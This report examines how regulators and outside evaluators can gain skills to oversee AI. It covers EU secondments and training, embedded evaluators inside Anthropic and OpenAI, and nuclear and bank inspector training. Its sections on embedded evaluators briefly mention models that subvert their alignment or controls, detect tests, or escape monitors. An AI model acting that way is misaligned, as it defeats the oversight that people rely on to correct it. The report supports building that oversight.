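The Commission can also borrow staff from member states, known as seconded national experts. Their employer, usually a ministry, regulator or other public body, keeps paying their salary and social security, and the Commission normally adds a daily allowance for living away from home. Under the Commission's general rules, the first term lasts between six months and two years, and extensions can usually bring the total to four years. Neither Virkkunen's answer nor the 2026 call for staff gives the number of seconded experts at the AI Office.

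The home authority benefits mainly when the seconded employee returns. A product inspector who spent two years on the safety unit's case teams would learn how evaluators choose a test, what they ask a provider for, and which excuses for missing data they accept. She would also know whom to call. Because both employers are public bodies, she would not have the divided loyalties of an engineer on loan from a developer.

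An authority that seconds an official to Brussels still pays her salary and has to manage without her. If it has five people working on AI, it loses a fifth of them for two years, and Article 70 requires its experts to be "permanently available". She may also decide to stay in Brussels. Small authorities have the most to learn from a secondment but the most difficulty covering the absence, so shorter stays or money for a replacement would help them most.

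A lawyer who spends her secondment at the AI Office drafting guidelines will get better at AI law, but this will do little to narrow the technical gap. The two employers should agree beforehand that she will work on evaluations, even if she starts by checking logs.

### Two training projects

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, commissioned two AI curricula at the request of the Greek authority. One of them, *Law & Compliance in AI Security & Data Protection*, is for data protection officers, who check how their own organisation handles personal data. It teaches partly through case studies, mainly on data protection law. Almada (2026) estimates that the online version takes about 15 hours of self-study. The material follows an AI application from early development to the end of its use and points out legal issues at each stage.

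The EDPB's technical curriculum, *Fundamentals of Secure AI Systems with Personal Data*, is for cybersecurity professionals and people who develop or deploy AI. Enrico Glerean, who wrote it, has turned it into an open book for learners and teachers. Glerean (2026) aims to explain the practical steps for building and running AI systems that are secure and comply with the law.

Both courses are therefore mainly for people whom regulators supervise. An inspector could still learn a lot from them, including what records a competent company should keep. The material is free, and both authors revised it in 2026, which is unusual for a government course and valuable in a field that changes this fast. But fifteen hours is about two working days, and half the study time the IAPP recommends for its multiple-choice exam. In that time an inspector can learn which questions to ask about a system's training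 data, but not how to test the system.

UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency, ran a European Commission-funded project for AI supervisors with the Dutch Authority for Digital Infrastructure (RDI). RDI's *Designing Institutional Frameworks for the Ethical Governance of AI in the Netherlands* (October 2023) announced the project, called *Supervising AI by Competent Authorities*. According to the Commission, it ran from December 2023 to December 2025 and served the RDI and Dutch and European working groups of AI supervisors. UNESCO first studied how authorities in Europe and elsewhere supervise AI, then developed case studies and tools, and finally consulted a wider group on recommendations.

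The project included training sessions and produced a toolkit for other authorities to train their own staff. Publications listed by RDI (2025) include lessons from practical supervision, a guide to labelling AI-generated content, and a case study of an algorithm that determines unemployment benefits. The benefits case is close to the work national authorities will do. Inspectors who practise on it have to think about a decision that affects a real person, which is harder than remembering which legal article applies.

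Supervisors also learned from each other. UNESCO's *Capacity Building for Competent Authorities on AI* (2025) includes the programme for a one-day roundtable in May 2025, with sessions on building up staff and organising supervision. SCAI, the Sorbonne's AI centre, advertised it as a forum for peer exchange, with short introductions followed by open discussion. This format is a good way to find out how another country divides the work among its regulators, but a poor way to learn to read an AI agent's transcript.

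Neither the EDPB nor UNESCO seems to have published any measure of what participants learned or did differently afterwards. A cheap way to find out would be to have participants review a test report with planted mistakes before the course, and a new version three months later.

### What an authority can do without an evaluator

The European Commission says that market surveillance authorities can demand a provider's documentation, data sets and source code, and can propose joint investigations with the Commission. A lawyer can write the demand and handle a refusal, but the authority gains very little from source code if nobody on its staff can read it.

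Someone without technical training can partly judge a test report. They can check whether it covers the version on sale, whether its totals add up, and whether the provider wrote down its pass mark before the test. With a good checklist, they can also ask about discarded runs and refusals, but the answers are harder to evaluate.

She can also commission an outside test, but somebody has to specify it. If the contract reads only "assess the system for bias", the contractor will choose the data, the measure and the threshold, and the authority won't know whether those choices were sensible.

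Suppose the AI Office suspects that a company has understated its model's hacking ability. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that the office can request information from the company under Article 91 of the AI Act. A provider that doesn't respond, or gives an incomplete or misleading answer, faces a fine. If the information isn't sufficient, the office can evaluate the model itself under Article 92, with access through a programming interface or even to the source code.

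| Step | Who could do it | Technical judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Decide which records to request | Lawyer and evaluator | Needed |
| State the legal basis, purpose and deadline | Lawyer | Not needed |
| Check that every requested file has arrived | Paralegal | Rarely needed |
| Check that the log includes every run | Auditor with technical help | Often needed |
| Judge whether the test could have revealed the ability | Evaluator | Needed |
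| Specify a new test, if necessary | Evaluator | Needed |
| Decide whether the company broke the law | Lawyer, with the evaluator's advice | Needed for part of the decision |

At the first step, a lawyer might ask for "all documents concerning cybersecurity evaluations" and receive thousands of slides. An evaluator would make a narrower request that is much harder to evade, asking for the run log exported from the test server, including discarded runs, with the model version, tools, step limit and number of attempts for each run.

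Suppose the company replies that its model solved 3 of 40 practice hacking tasks (7.5%) and that the company's own limit is 20%. The paralegal confirms that all the files are there. The lawyer sees that the result is well under the limit and might close the case.

The evaluator notices that the model had one attempt at each task. A real attacker can try again. If the model has a 7.5% chance on every attempt at every task, and the attempts are independent, then the share of tasks it would solve at least once in ten attempts is, on average,

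1 − (1 − 0.075)^10 ≈ 0.54

That is 54%, far over the limit. But a model that always solves three easy tasks and never solves the other 37 would score 7.5% with either one attempt at each task or ten. The company's report doesn't show which kind of model this is, so the evaluator would ask for ten attempts at each task. If the company hasn't run them, the AI Office has a specific reason to run the test itself.

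The lawyer could have done this calculation but didn't, because nothing in the file showed that the number of attempts mattered. A short course could teach her to ask about attempts, and that would probably be its most useful hour. But the next report will have a different weakness, such as a missing tool or a model that detects the test, and no checklist will cover them all.

### One central pool or experts in every authority

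The official reason for sharing experts is to strengthen national authorities. The European Commission's *Recital 151*, part of the AI Act's explanatory preamble, gives this reason for letting countries call on the scientific panel. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 84 Union AI Testing Support Structures* reproduces a similar passage about the testing centres.

The argument is stronger because evaluators are scarce. If each of the 27 member states hired three model evaluators, they would need 81, about twice the staff of the AI Office's safety unit. Many would also have too little work. An evaluator who runs two serious tests a year in a small country will fall behind one who runs two a month in Brussels. She'll also have no colleague to check her work, and she may not stay long.

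A shared pool works much better when many countries have the same problem than when their problems differ. If 27 authorities worry about one chatbot, a single team of three can examine it for all of them. But if each authority wants help with its own country's benefits algorithm, the 27 requests need 81 places on teams of three, and the panel has 60 members, most of whom have other jobs. The systems will also be in different languages and apply different national rules, so an outside expert would still need local help.

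The procedure has another weakness, which more panel members wouldn't fix. An authority must recognise a problem before it can explain why it needs an expert. In the hacking example, a lawyer who accepted the 7.5% figure would never have written to the panel. An authority without technical staff may ask for help too rarely or about the wrong things, and officials in Brussels would see few requests and could conclude that it had few problems.

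Each country needs at least one or two people who can spot a suspicious result, write a precise question and understand the answer. They don't need to know how to build a sandbox. If a country has several regulators supervising AI, these people could serve all of them, and each could spend their first six months on secondment to the AI Office's safety unit. The panel, the contractors and, once they exist, the testing centres can run the lengthy tests.

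## Outside evaluators working inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Officials on loan to the EU's AI Office learn how to question a developer, but they still see the company from outside. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic invited embedded evaluators into their offices to carry out inspections. Any training the evaluators receive is a by-product, but it may be valuable because no course can show how a frontier developer builds a model and decides what to do with it.

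### Three placements

The first placement was a pilot at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August. METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher, according to CNA, a Singaporean broadcaster. The researchers found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system. OpenAI says it has patched those that affected its production safeguards, but neither nonprofit had verified this.

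On 18 September Anthropic announced a much larger arrangement with the consultancy Accenture. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will work inside Anthropic to test its models and safeguards. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years, as The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports. On 15 October Anthropic announced the third placement, a team of six from METR.

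| | METR and Redwood at OpenAI | Faculty at Anthropic | METR at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Two | No number given | Six |
| Length | Three weeks | Investment planned over five years | No end date given |
| Equipment | OpenAI devices that never left the premises | Not specified | Anthropic laptops and office space |
| Access | Internal code, documentation and some technical staff, with an escort on site | "Comparable to an employee's", as promised in September | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams |
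| Who pays | METR takes no fee for risk assessments | Anthropic pays Accenture | METR uses its own funding |
| Publication | A broad summary, which OpenAI could redact | Not settled when Anthropic announced the deal | No approval needed, but Anthropic can require narrow redactions |

In the pilot, the evaluators could read much more than they could publish. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public received only the summary. Unlike in some earlier evaluations, METR and Redwood couldn't disclose OpenAI's redactions on their own. They said they expected more transparency next time.

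METR has much better terms at Anthropic. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters report, says that Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings and that METR may publicly question a redaction without revealing the redacted material. Anthropic also encourages its employees to talk to METR's team as they would to colleagues who work on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

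News reports differ slightly on what METR may see. NDTV lists customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture as off limits. UA.News lists the same categories as material that Anthropic may cut from a report, and CNA mentions only "certain" details of the architecture. An evaluator can judge whether removing a piece of evidence misleads the reader only if she has seen it.

Anthropic is sorting its outside evaluators into three tiers. In the first, evaluators investigate a narrow question and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in this tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators in the second tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can challenge. The third tier adds employee-like access, and in October METR was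 the only evaluator in it.

A new evaluation group could start in the first tier and later move up, since Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access after the review. But Anthropic decides who moves up. If a first-tier group's findings are embarrassing, the company can refuse to publish them and then refuse to move the group to a higher tier. Nothing suggests that Anthropic has done this, but a group hoping to move up will know that it could.

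The terms followed difficult negotiations. Reuters had reported that both companies sought significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks said that Anthropic had since become more open. The day before Anthropic's announcement, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access.

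### OpenAI's agreements in November

The agreements OpenAI signed on 16 November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire go further than its summer pilot, but do not give independent evaluators the "employee-like access" that its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that Transluce does not have comparable access.

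Transluce's staff will spend six weeks at OpenAI from early December, reviewing the company's own tests for problems such as deception and manipulation. They can use a few models, including at least one that OpenAI hasn't released, and read the models' raw reasoning. They can also read many transcripts from earlier training and test runs. OpenAI provides computing power and devices but pays no fee. It must approve each person Transluce sends, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest.

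Transluce may ask for more access during the evaluation, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it requested, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions. It cannot publish any results on unreleased models, which nobody outside OpenAI can otherwise test. The unredacted report goes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can at least compare the full findings with the public ones. Transluce can also take disputes to this committee.

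Apollo Research's stay at OpenAI is longer, and its rule about conversations is more complicated. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a study of subversion, meaning attempts by a model to undermine its own or a successor's alignment or controls. Apollo will examine whether training encourages subversion, whether tests can provoke it, whether it happens in internal use and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. Apollo may publish what an employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, as quoted by thezvi. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may say so.

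Suppose an engineer mentions over lunch that somebody switched off a monitor for a weekend. If OpenAI hasn't cleared her to talk to the assessors, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before discussing this properly. If she has been cleared, Apollo has a lead and must look for the log. Having to look for the log is reasonable, since a good auditor would do that anyway. The requirement to involve OpenAI is much worse, because employees with something awkward to report may be the least willing to do it with the company's knowledge.

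METR's first assessment will cover misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run so far. METR sets its own priorities within that run, but Mother Jones found a footnote in which OpenAI concedes that the scope is narrower than METR had proposed. Goodfire will study models' internals during training to help with debugging, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* adds that Goodfire will publish some of its findings. Thezvi thinks this looks a lot like contract work, and that seems right.

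Sydney Von Arx of Nightingale complained to NPR that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack, where employees discuss their work. She also thought only two of the four could talk to any employees. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to people it hasn't cleared, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the access covers the tools and models that matter most for checking its safety claims.

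### What evaluators learn inside

An outsider who tests a released model can observe its behaviour but not how that behaviour developed. Apollo will have training checkpoints (copies of a model saved partway through training) and records of the developer's attempts to correct the model's behaviour. An evaluator can use these to find out when a bad behaviour appeared and whether a correction removed it or only hid it. The two researchers in the summer pilot could read OpenAI's internal code, so they could look for gaps in a safeguard without guessing how it worked.

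Evaluators can also learn how the company makes decisions. In its September announcement, Anthropic promised that they could "follow the decisions that govern how those models are built and deployed", as quoted in ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*. Someone who has watched a release meeting knows who can delay a release and whether anyone ever does, details that a written safety policy may omit.

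They may also learn how little the insiders know. Between August and October, METR separately reviewed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's researchers were also very uncertain about it. Seeing this is useful for evaluators, who might otherwise assume that the developer has the answer and is hiding it.

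Much of this knowledge is closer to an auditor's than to an evaluator's. The organisations that have sent people so far specialise in testing or studying models, so the placements mainly teach model evaluators how a company works and do very little for auditors who lack machine-learning skills. Each team could include one experienced auditor. The auditor would check whether the lists of runs and alarms were complete while the evaluators read the transcripts, and by the end each would understand much more of the other's work. An auditor who has never worked in AI should also pass a developer's check for conflicts of interest fairly easily.

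### What they may take to the next assignment

Developers worry, with some reason, that evaluators will carry secrets to rivals. METR has worked inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, and Accenture plans to do the same job for other developers. Keeping the laptops on the premises protects the files, but not the information evaluators remember.

METR's review of Anthropic's research speed shows how sensitive this knowledge can be. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that a small team spent 11 weeks studying internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. The team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, though the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers speed up.

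Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would harm Anthropic commercially and show others how to go faster, which would increase the risks that worry METR. This is a good argument for keeping the evidence from the public, but it also means that a few METR employees hold information about Anthropic that would be valuable to OpenAI.

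METR handled the redactions about as well as anyone could. It published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing, though they still have to trust METR's judgement on what that evidence shows.

An evaluator can share her knowledge more easily if she separates methods from facts. She can check anywhere whether a monitor covers every route by which an agent can run commands, but the particular route that OpenAI's monitor missed is confidential, at least until OpenAI has fixed it. Separating the two is harder in practice, because a very specific question can reveal what she saw elsewhere. Transluce's fairly detailed list of terms for its pilot restricts what it can publish but doesn't mention what its staff may use on a later assignment. The parties should agree on what staff may reuse before the placement starts.

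Trainers could also use evaluators' findings without revealing secrets. METR and Redwood could design a monitoring system for an invented company, give it the kind of weakness they found, and have trainees look for it. Otherwise, most of the pilot's lessons will stay with two people and in a 61-page report that the public can't read.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes cool-off periods among its protocols. A cooling-off period protects secrets, but it uses up people. Suppose evaluators spend four months inside one developer and then have to wait a year before entering another. Each of them can then work inside a developer for 4 months out of every 16, so keeping six places filled takes

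6 × 16 / 4 = 24 people.

An organisation could avoid this by keeping the same six people at the same developer, but that would raise the risk of capture. Separate teams for each developer have a similar drawback, and they would stop evaluators from comparing companies, which is one of the best reasons to send them to more than one. I think a shorter wait with a ban on discussing named projects would be a better compromise while evaluators are scarce.

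### Who will work for Accenture

The Accenture deal could change the supply of evaluators more than all the other placements together. If the two companies spend $2 billion evenly over five years, they will spend $400 million a year, enough for about 870 people at the $460,000 per person that AVERI was budgeting. That is more than eight times the roughly 100 technical staff at the UK institute. Much of the money may go to computing power, but even a quarter of the annual amount would pay for over 200 people.

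It is unclear where Accenture would find the evaluators. Neither ITPro nor The Straits Times reports how Faculty will recruit or train them, and Anthropic said in September that the details of the arrangement were "still being worked out". If Faculty hires people away from METR or the UK institute, the total number of evaluators won't rise. The Valencia course has 40 places and couldn't supply nearly enough people, so Faculty would have to train most of its evaluators itself.

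Accenture has a large group of employees who know Anthropic's products. Anthropic (2025) announced that about 30,000 of them would receive training on Claude, its AI model, as part of a commercial partnership to help businesses use it. Anthropic considers Accenture's knowledge of how businesses use AI a reason to choose it as an evaluator. A consultant who has installed Claude at an insurance company knows things about how Claude is used day to day that a METR researcher may not. But her job has been to make the model succeed, and she would need to learn elicitation and experiment design almost from the beginning.

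METR's team already works inside Anthropic and is the obvious choice to train Faculty's recruits. If the recruits spent their first months working under that team, they would learn on real cases, with somebody to catch their mistakes. METR would have to agree, and with six people it may feel that it already has enough work.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists expertise first among the things evaluators need, including understanding how a test can go wrong. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, likewise said that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. Hugging Face is in early talks to become one of Anthropic's evaluators, so she has an interest in the question, but she is right, because a badly trained evaluator with an employee's access will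 mostly make more confident mistakes.

### Money, friends and access

On the day Anthropic announced the Accenture deal, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter asking for embedded evaluators to be "meaningfully independent". Under the letter's minimum conditions, The Straits Times reports, frontier developers should not own or govern an evaluator or have other significant business with it, and no payment should depend on what the evaluator finds.

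Jefferson Public Radio describes what appears to be the same letter, which by then had more than 200 signatories. The signatories also want evaluators to have full editorial control and to disclose and reduce conflicts of interest. They think developers should admit several groups and give each the same access as the developers' own safety employees.

Accenture seems to fail the condition about other business. It has a business group built around Anthropic's products, so a harsh report on Claude could hurt its sales. Anthropic has replied to the objection about money that the work is urgent and that, in the long run, funding should come from pooled or government sources. That change in funding would remove the fee but leave the commercial partnership in place. Accenture could keep Faculty's evaluators apart from its sales staff, with separate managers and bonuses, but outsiders would need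 some way to check this.

METR and Transluce don't take fees for these assessments, so they avoid the problem of payment. But they depend on developers for access, which is very valuable to them. According to METR's *Featured Research* page, companies have given it access and tokens (free use of their models) for its research as well as its evaluations. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the California legislator behind the state's auditor laws, told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators admit to being careful because they want companies to let them back in. Even a government can lose access when the arrangement is voluntary. ITPro carried a report that Anthropic had left the UK institute out of its pre-release tests of one model, Mythos 5.1.

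David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, is among the critics who have questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR responds that it takes no money from AI companies or their executives. That answers a charge of bribery, but the critics are raising a milder concern, that evaluators find it harder to accuse a company of carelessness when some of their friends work there.

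Strict rules against such ties would exclude many of the few people who can do the work. Evaluators could instead declare their ties publicly, and a developer could give a second team with different ties access to the same evidence. If the teams disagreed, readers would learn something about how much the findings depend on who does the evaluation. OpenAI itself screens Transluce's staff for conflicts of interest, which is awkward because the conflicts that matter most are with the interests of OpenAI's critics, not with OpenAI's own. An outside body would be better placed to do this screening.

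### Whether six people are enough

Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs told Global Security Mag that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," though he would still prefer METR's placement to nothing. He worries that the team will spend most of its time keeping up with internal reviews, test results and incident reports, and that nobody will examine the rest. Anthropic compared its scheme to resident inspectors in large banks, but Krell pointed out that those banks get whole teams with rotating staff.

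The answer depends on what the six people are trying to find out. To show that fewer than 5% of a monitor's alarms were mishandled, they need a random sample of 59 without a single failure, whether the company has 4,000 alarms or 40,000. Six people can manage that in a few days. But if only one of 40,000 alarms was mishandled, and that one was the disaster, a sample of 59 has a chance of

59 / 40,000 ≈ 0.15%

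of including it. To have a 95% chance, they would need to read 38,000 alarms. AI agents could do a first reading, but they proved unreliable in the Hugging Face investigation.

A small team can therefore learn a good deal about how a company usually behaves, but very little about its rarest failures unless somebody tells it where to look, which is why access to employees matters so much. This limit also favours narrow assignments such as Apollo's, in which six people spend four months on one kind of risk. If such a team reports no problems, that is evidence about that risk alone.

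Lawmakers may eventually decide how many outside evaluators a developer must admit, and on what terms. California's governor asked a group of experts to report in November on whether to require embedded evaluators at the companies that build the most powerful systems, and whether to define an adequate audit. The recommendations his administration published that month called for licensed assessors to give regulators their unredacted findings. Under such a rule, METR could show a regulator the evidence it had to leave out of its public report on Anthropic, and the regulator would need staff who could understand it.

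## How bank and nuclear regulators train and rotate on-site inspectors

American regulators have kept inspectors at nuclear plants and large banks for decades. They have had to decide how much inspectors must know before working alone and how long they may stay at one site. METR's placement at Anthropic, by contrast, has no published end date. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has documented its decisions on these questions unusually well in its published inspection manual, which for some jobs gives the hours a trainee should spend on each study task.

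### How a nuclear inspector qualifies

The NRC's *Qualification Program for Reactor Inspectors* (2025) gives inspectors 24 months to complete their training. It covers 17 tracks, including plant operations, fire protection and cybersecurity. Managers can give credit for earlier experience, such as operating a reactor.

A new NRC inspector starts with self-study and simple tasks at a plant. According to the NRC's *General Overview of the Inspector Training and Qualification Program* (2023), this basic level takes several months and includes short courses on reactor concepts, ethics and the handling of allegations. The trainee's supervisor then certifies her for small inspections under close supervision. At the next level she takes courses in communication, gathering information and finding the root cause of a failure, and does the technical work of her own track.

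The NRC's *Reactor Operations Inspector Technical Proficiency Training and Qualification Journal* (2023) sets operations inspectors eight self-study tasks, five of which add up to 130 hours. It allots 40 hours to federal regulations, 34 to the rules on maintenance, 26 to a plant's technical specifications (the operating limits that the NRC has approved for it), 20 to judging whether damaged equipment can still do its safety job, and 10 to learning when the NRC may choose not to enforce a requirement.

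Each task ends in a conversation with a supervisor or a qualified inspector. In the task on damaged equipment, for example, the trainee checks at least two of a plant's recent decisions to keep using a system against the official guidance, then discusses what she would ask the plant's staff. A trainee in AI oversight could do the same with two decisions to release a model despite a known fault.

Operations inspectors also take a full series of courses on one type of reactor. The NRC teaches these courses in classrooms and simulated control rooms, and trainees need 70% to pass most written exams. Anyone who fails can study the material again and retake that part.

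Training helps less if the agency then sends the inspector to a type of plant the course didn't cover. In the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC's First-line Nuclear Defenders*, a former NRC instructor describes two mismatches between inspectors and reactor types. One student had worked for 30 years on pressurised-water reactors, one of the two main American designs. The NRC put him on the course for the other design, boiling-water reactors. Another student did very well on the boiling-water course and soon afterwards got a post at a pressurised-water plant.

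### The path for resident inspectors

Resident inspectors, who work at a plant full time, can qualify by a newer route that relies much less on courses. It has three phases, according to the NRC's *General Overview of the C-17 Resident Inspector Training and Qualification Program* (2025).

| Phase | Usual length | What the trainee learns to do | Final check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fundamental | A few weeks | Enter a plant safely, recognise an allegation, respond to an emergency | A mentor judges each task |
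| Basic | Several months | Tour the control room, choose what to inspect, inspect under supervision | Her manager watches her work at a plant |
| Apprentice | The rest of the 24 months | Do the daily work alone, and learn the harder parts from the senior resident | A practical assessment by a board |

The NRC's *Resident Inspector Technical Proficiency Training and Qualification Journal and Instructions for Completion* (2025) requires only four courses: the reactor series, site access, root-cause investigation and the basics of risk calculation. For everything else, the trainee practises until she thinks she can do the task alone, then asks a mentor to watch. The mentor records either "met standards" or "not ready yet", with reasons.

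Many of the tasks involve ordinary plant records. The trainee reads operator logs and the day's fault reports, attends the morning meetings and decides what to ask about. An AI auditor needs the same skill when a developer gives her a log of 4,000 alarms.

The NRC drew up the list of tasks by asking two focus groups of strong senior resident inspectors and recently qualified resident inspectors what the job involves. The recently qualified inspectors matter because they still remember what confused them. AI organisations could copy this step within weeks.

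Training new inspectors takes up mentors' time more than any other resource. The NRC wants mentors to be highly skilled inspectors, and managers must give them enough time away from their own inspections. Mentors should also travel with trainees, partly so that trainees don't get in the way of plant staff. An agency with few experienced inspectors therefore has to do fewer inspections while it trains new ones.

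### The board

On the standard route, the trainee finally faces an oral board of at least three people for about two hours. A manager chairs it, but the trainee's own supervisor may not. The NRC tells boards to limit purely technical questions and not to test recall of facts. Boards should instead describe a situation and ask what the trainee would do.

Future resident inspectors get more time to prepare. They receive their scenarios 30 to 45 days before they meet the board, gather the data, and present their conclusions in a session that usually takes two to three hours. Board members write down their own judgements before discussing them, which keeps a senior member from deciding the result by speaking first.

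One weakness of both boards is that the examiners work for the agency that needs the inspector. Another is that a handful of scenarios is too few to measure how many real faults she would find.

The board also provides a check on the training. On the standard route, the chair reports candidates' weaknesses to headquarters within 30 days, without naming them. If five candidates in a row misunderstand the same rule, the course is probably at fault. AI course organisers could ask employers for similar reports on their graduates, which would take almost no effort.

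### Staying qualified

The NRC's *Maintaining Qualifications* (2025) requires qualified operations inspectors to complete at least 72 hours of technical training every three years, including at least 36 hours in a simulator course. All inspectors also receive annual training on changes and weak points in the inspection programme.

An operations inspector who moves to a plant with an unfamiliar type of reactor has up to 24 months to complete the training for it. The NRC added this rule in 2005 in response to a recommendation from its inspector general. The deadline is long enough that an inspector could spend a good part of her posting inspecting a design she hasn't fully studied.

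The refresher training must cover the rule on which changes a plant may make without asking the NRC first. The NRC added this subject after problems at the Fort Calhoun and San Onofre plants. San Onofre's owner had replaced its steam generators with ones of a somewhat different design. One leaked in January 2012, and the plant never ran again. So even in an industry that changes slowly, inspectors needed extra training in recognizing important changes.

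### How long an inspector may stay at one site

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) long limited resident inspectors to seven years at one site. In 1997 the Commission asked its staff to weigh objectivity against continuity of expertise and experience when setting the length of assignments (NRC, 1997). An inspector who has spent years at a plant knows which pumps are weak and which managers are evasive, but she may also have social ties to those managers, for example through their children's school.

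In September 2025 the Commission raised the limit from seven years to ten. *Staff Requirements* (Safford, 2025) attributes the change to continued difficulty in filling resident posts. Commissioner Christopher Hanson had written in *Commissioner Hanson’s Comments on SECY-25-0042* (2025) that inspectors have to live near their plants, so the old limit forced them to move at least every seven years. If every inspector stayed as long as the rules allow, the new limit would cut forced moves by 30%, from one post in seven each year to one in ten.

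Rotating inspectors to keep them tough can leave a regulator with fewer experienced staff if some quit rather than move. Kandrac and Schlusche (2021), in *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking*, studied a federal office that supervised savings banks and moved from Little Rock to Dallas in 1983. Most of the supervisory staff left instead of moving, examinations became less frequent, and the savings banks in the district took more risk than similar ones elsewhere.

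The NRC tries to limit both problems through its rules for fuel plants, which process nuclear material. Under *Fuel Cycle Resident Inspection Program* (2026), a promotion at the same site doesn't restart the ten years, and inspectors normally can't return to a site they have left. They normally stay at least four years before relocating again. The new inspector typically overlaps with the old one for about three months, although sudden departures can make this impossible. For reactors, the NRC's *Resident Inspector Site Turnover* (2025) sets out a formal handover of duties and site knowledge.

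Residents must also spend at least one week a year inspecting another site. A manager watches each inspector at work once a year where practicable and writes an assessment of her objectivity. The NRC's *Oversight and Objectivity of Inspectors and Examiners at Licensee Facilities* defines objectivity as freedom from both partiality and antagonism towards the plant. People in AI worry mostly about evaluators who are too friendly and can easily forget about antagonism, but an inspector who treats every missing file as a cover-up will also draw bad conclusions.

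NRC managers have to check whether the inspector independently verifies the plant's information and whether the facts support her findings. They also ask the plant's managers how inspections are going. This can expose a rude or careless inspector, but it also lets a plant complain about a strict one, so the NRC tells its managers to check whether complaints are valid before acting on them.

At fuel plants, the NRC expects resident inspectors to be generalists, while specialists from its regional offices carry out in-depth inspections of subjects such as radiation and security. Residents spend at least 50 hours a year on site late at night, at weekends or on holidays, and they vary the times to keep them unpredictable.

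Reactor inspection has recently shifted towards resident inspectors and away from visiting specialists. Nilsen (2026), in *Trump has undermined the agency tasked with making sure America never has*, reported a proposal to cut total inspection hours by 40% while sparing residents. The NRC later adopted changes that keep at least two residents at each operating plant, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC adopts ROP updates* (2026). The NRC argues that plants have improved since 2000 and that some inspections found very little. That may be true, but inspections that find little can still help prevent problems. Fewer specialist visits also mean that the residents, who are generalists, have fewer people to correct them.

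### How bank examiners qualify

Bank examiners usually train for longer than nuclear inspectors. They work toward a commission, the formal authority to lead an examination, which has usually taken three to five years to earn. Recruits take courses, assist on examinations and must pass their agency's tests. They learn to rate a bank from 1 to 5 on its capital, assets, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. Many learn on small banks, where a trainee can see the whole business.

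The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, keeps resident teams of examiners at the largest ones. An examiner-in-charge leads each team, and its members concentrate on areas such as credit, market risk, technology and compliance. The OCC has generally rotated examiners-in-charge after about five years, half the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's new limit.

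Economists and mathematicians at the OCC join examinations of banks' quantitative models. They can check a model's data and assumptions and compare its forecasts with what later happened, while the generalist examiners know what the bank uses the model for and what it promised to fix last year. Banks must also check their own models. The Federal Reserve and the OCC told them in *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) to have models challenged by people with the competence, incentives and influence to do it properly.

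A large on-site team can still miss a change in a bank's risk model. In 2012 JPMorgan Chase lost at least $6.2 billion on derivatives, although the OCC had about 65 examiners on site. That January the bank had given the trading unit a new model for value at risk, an estimate of how much the unit could lose on a bad day. The new model roughly halved the estimate, which made a growing position look safer.

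The Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations found in *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013) that the bank's reports to the OCC had mentioned breached limits and the new risk model, but that examiners didn't follow up. The examiners had the evidence and the access, but they also needed to recognize that when a risk estimate halves overnight without a matching fall in the positions, there is reason to examine the model.

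### Whether job moves buy leniency or carry skill

Many people who oversee companies later work for them, and many used to work for them. One interpretation is that examiners go easy on a bank in the hope of a job there. Another is that banks hire examiners because they understand the rules, and regulators hire bankers because they know where the problems are. Federal law makes senior examiners wait a year before joining a bank they supervised, which guards against favoritism while only briefly delaying banks from hiring them for their expertise.

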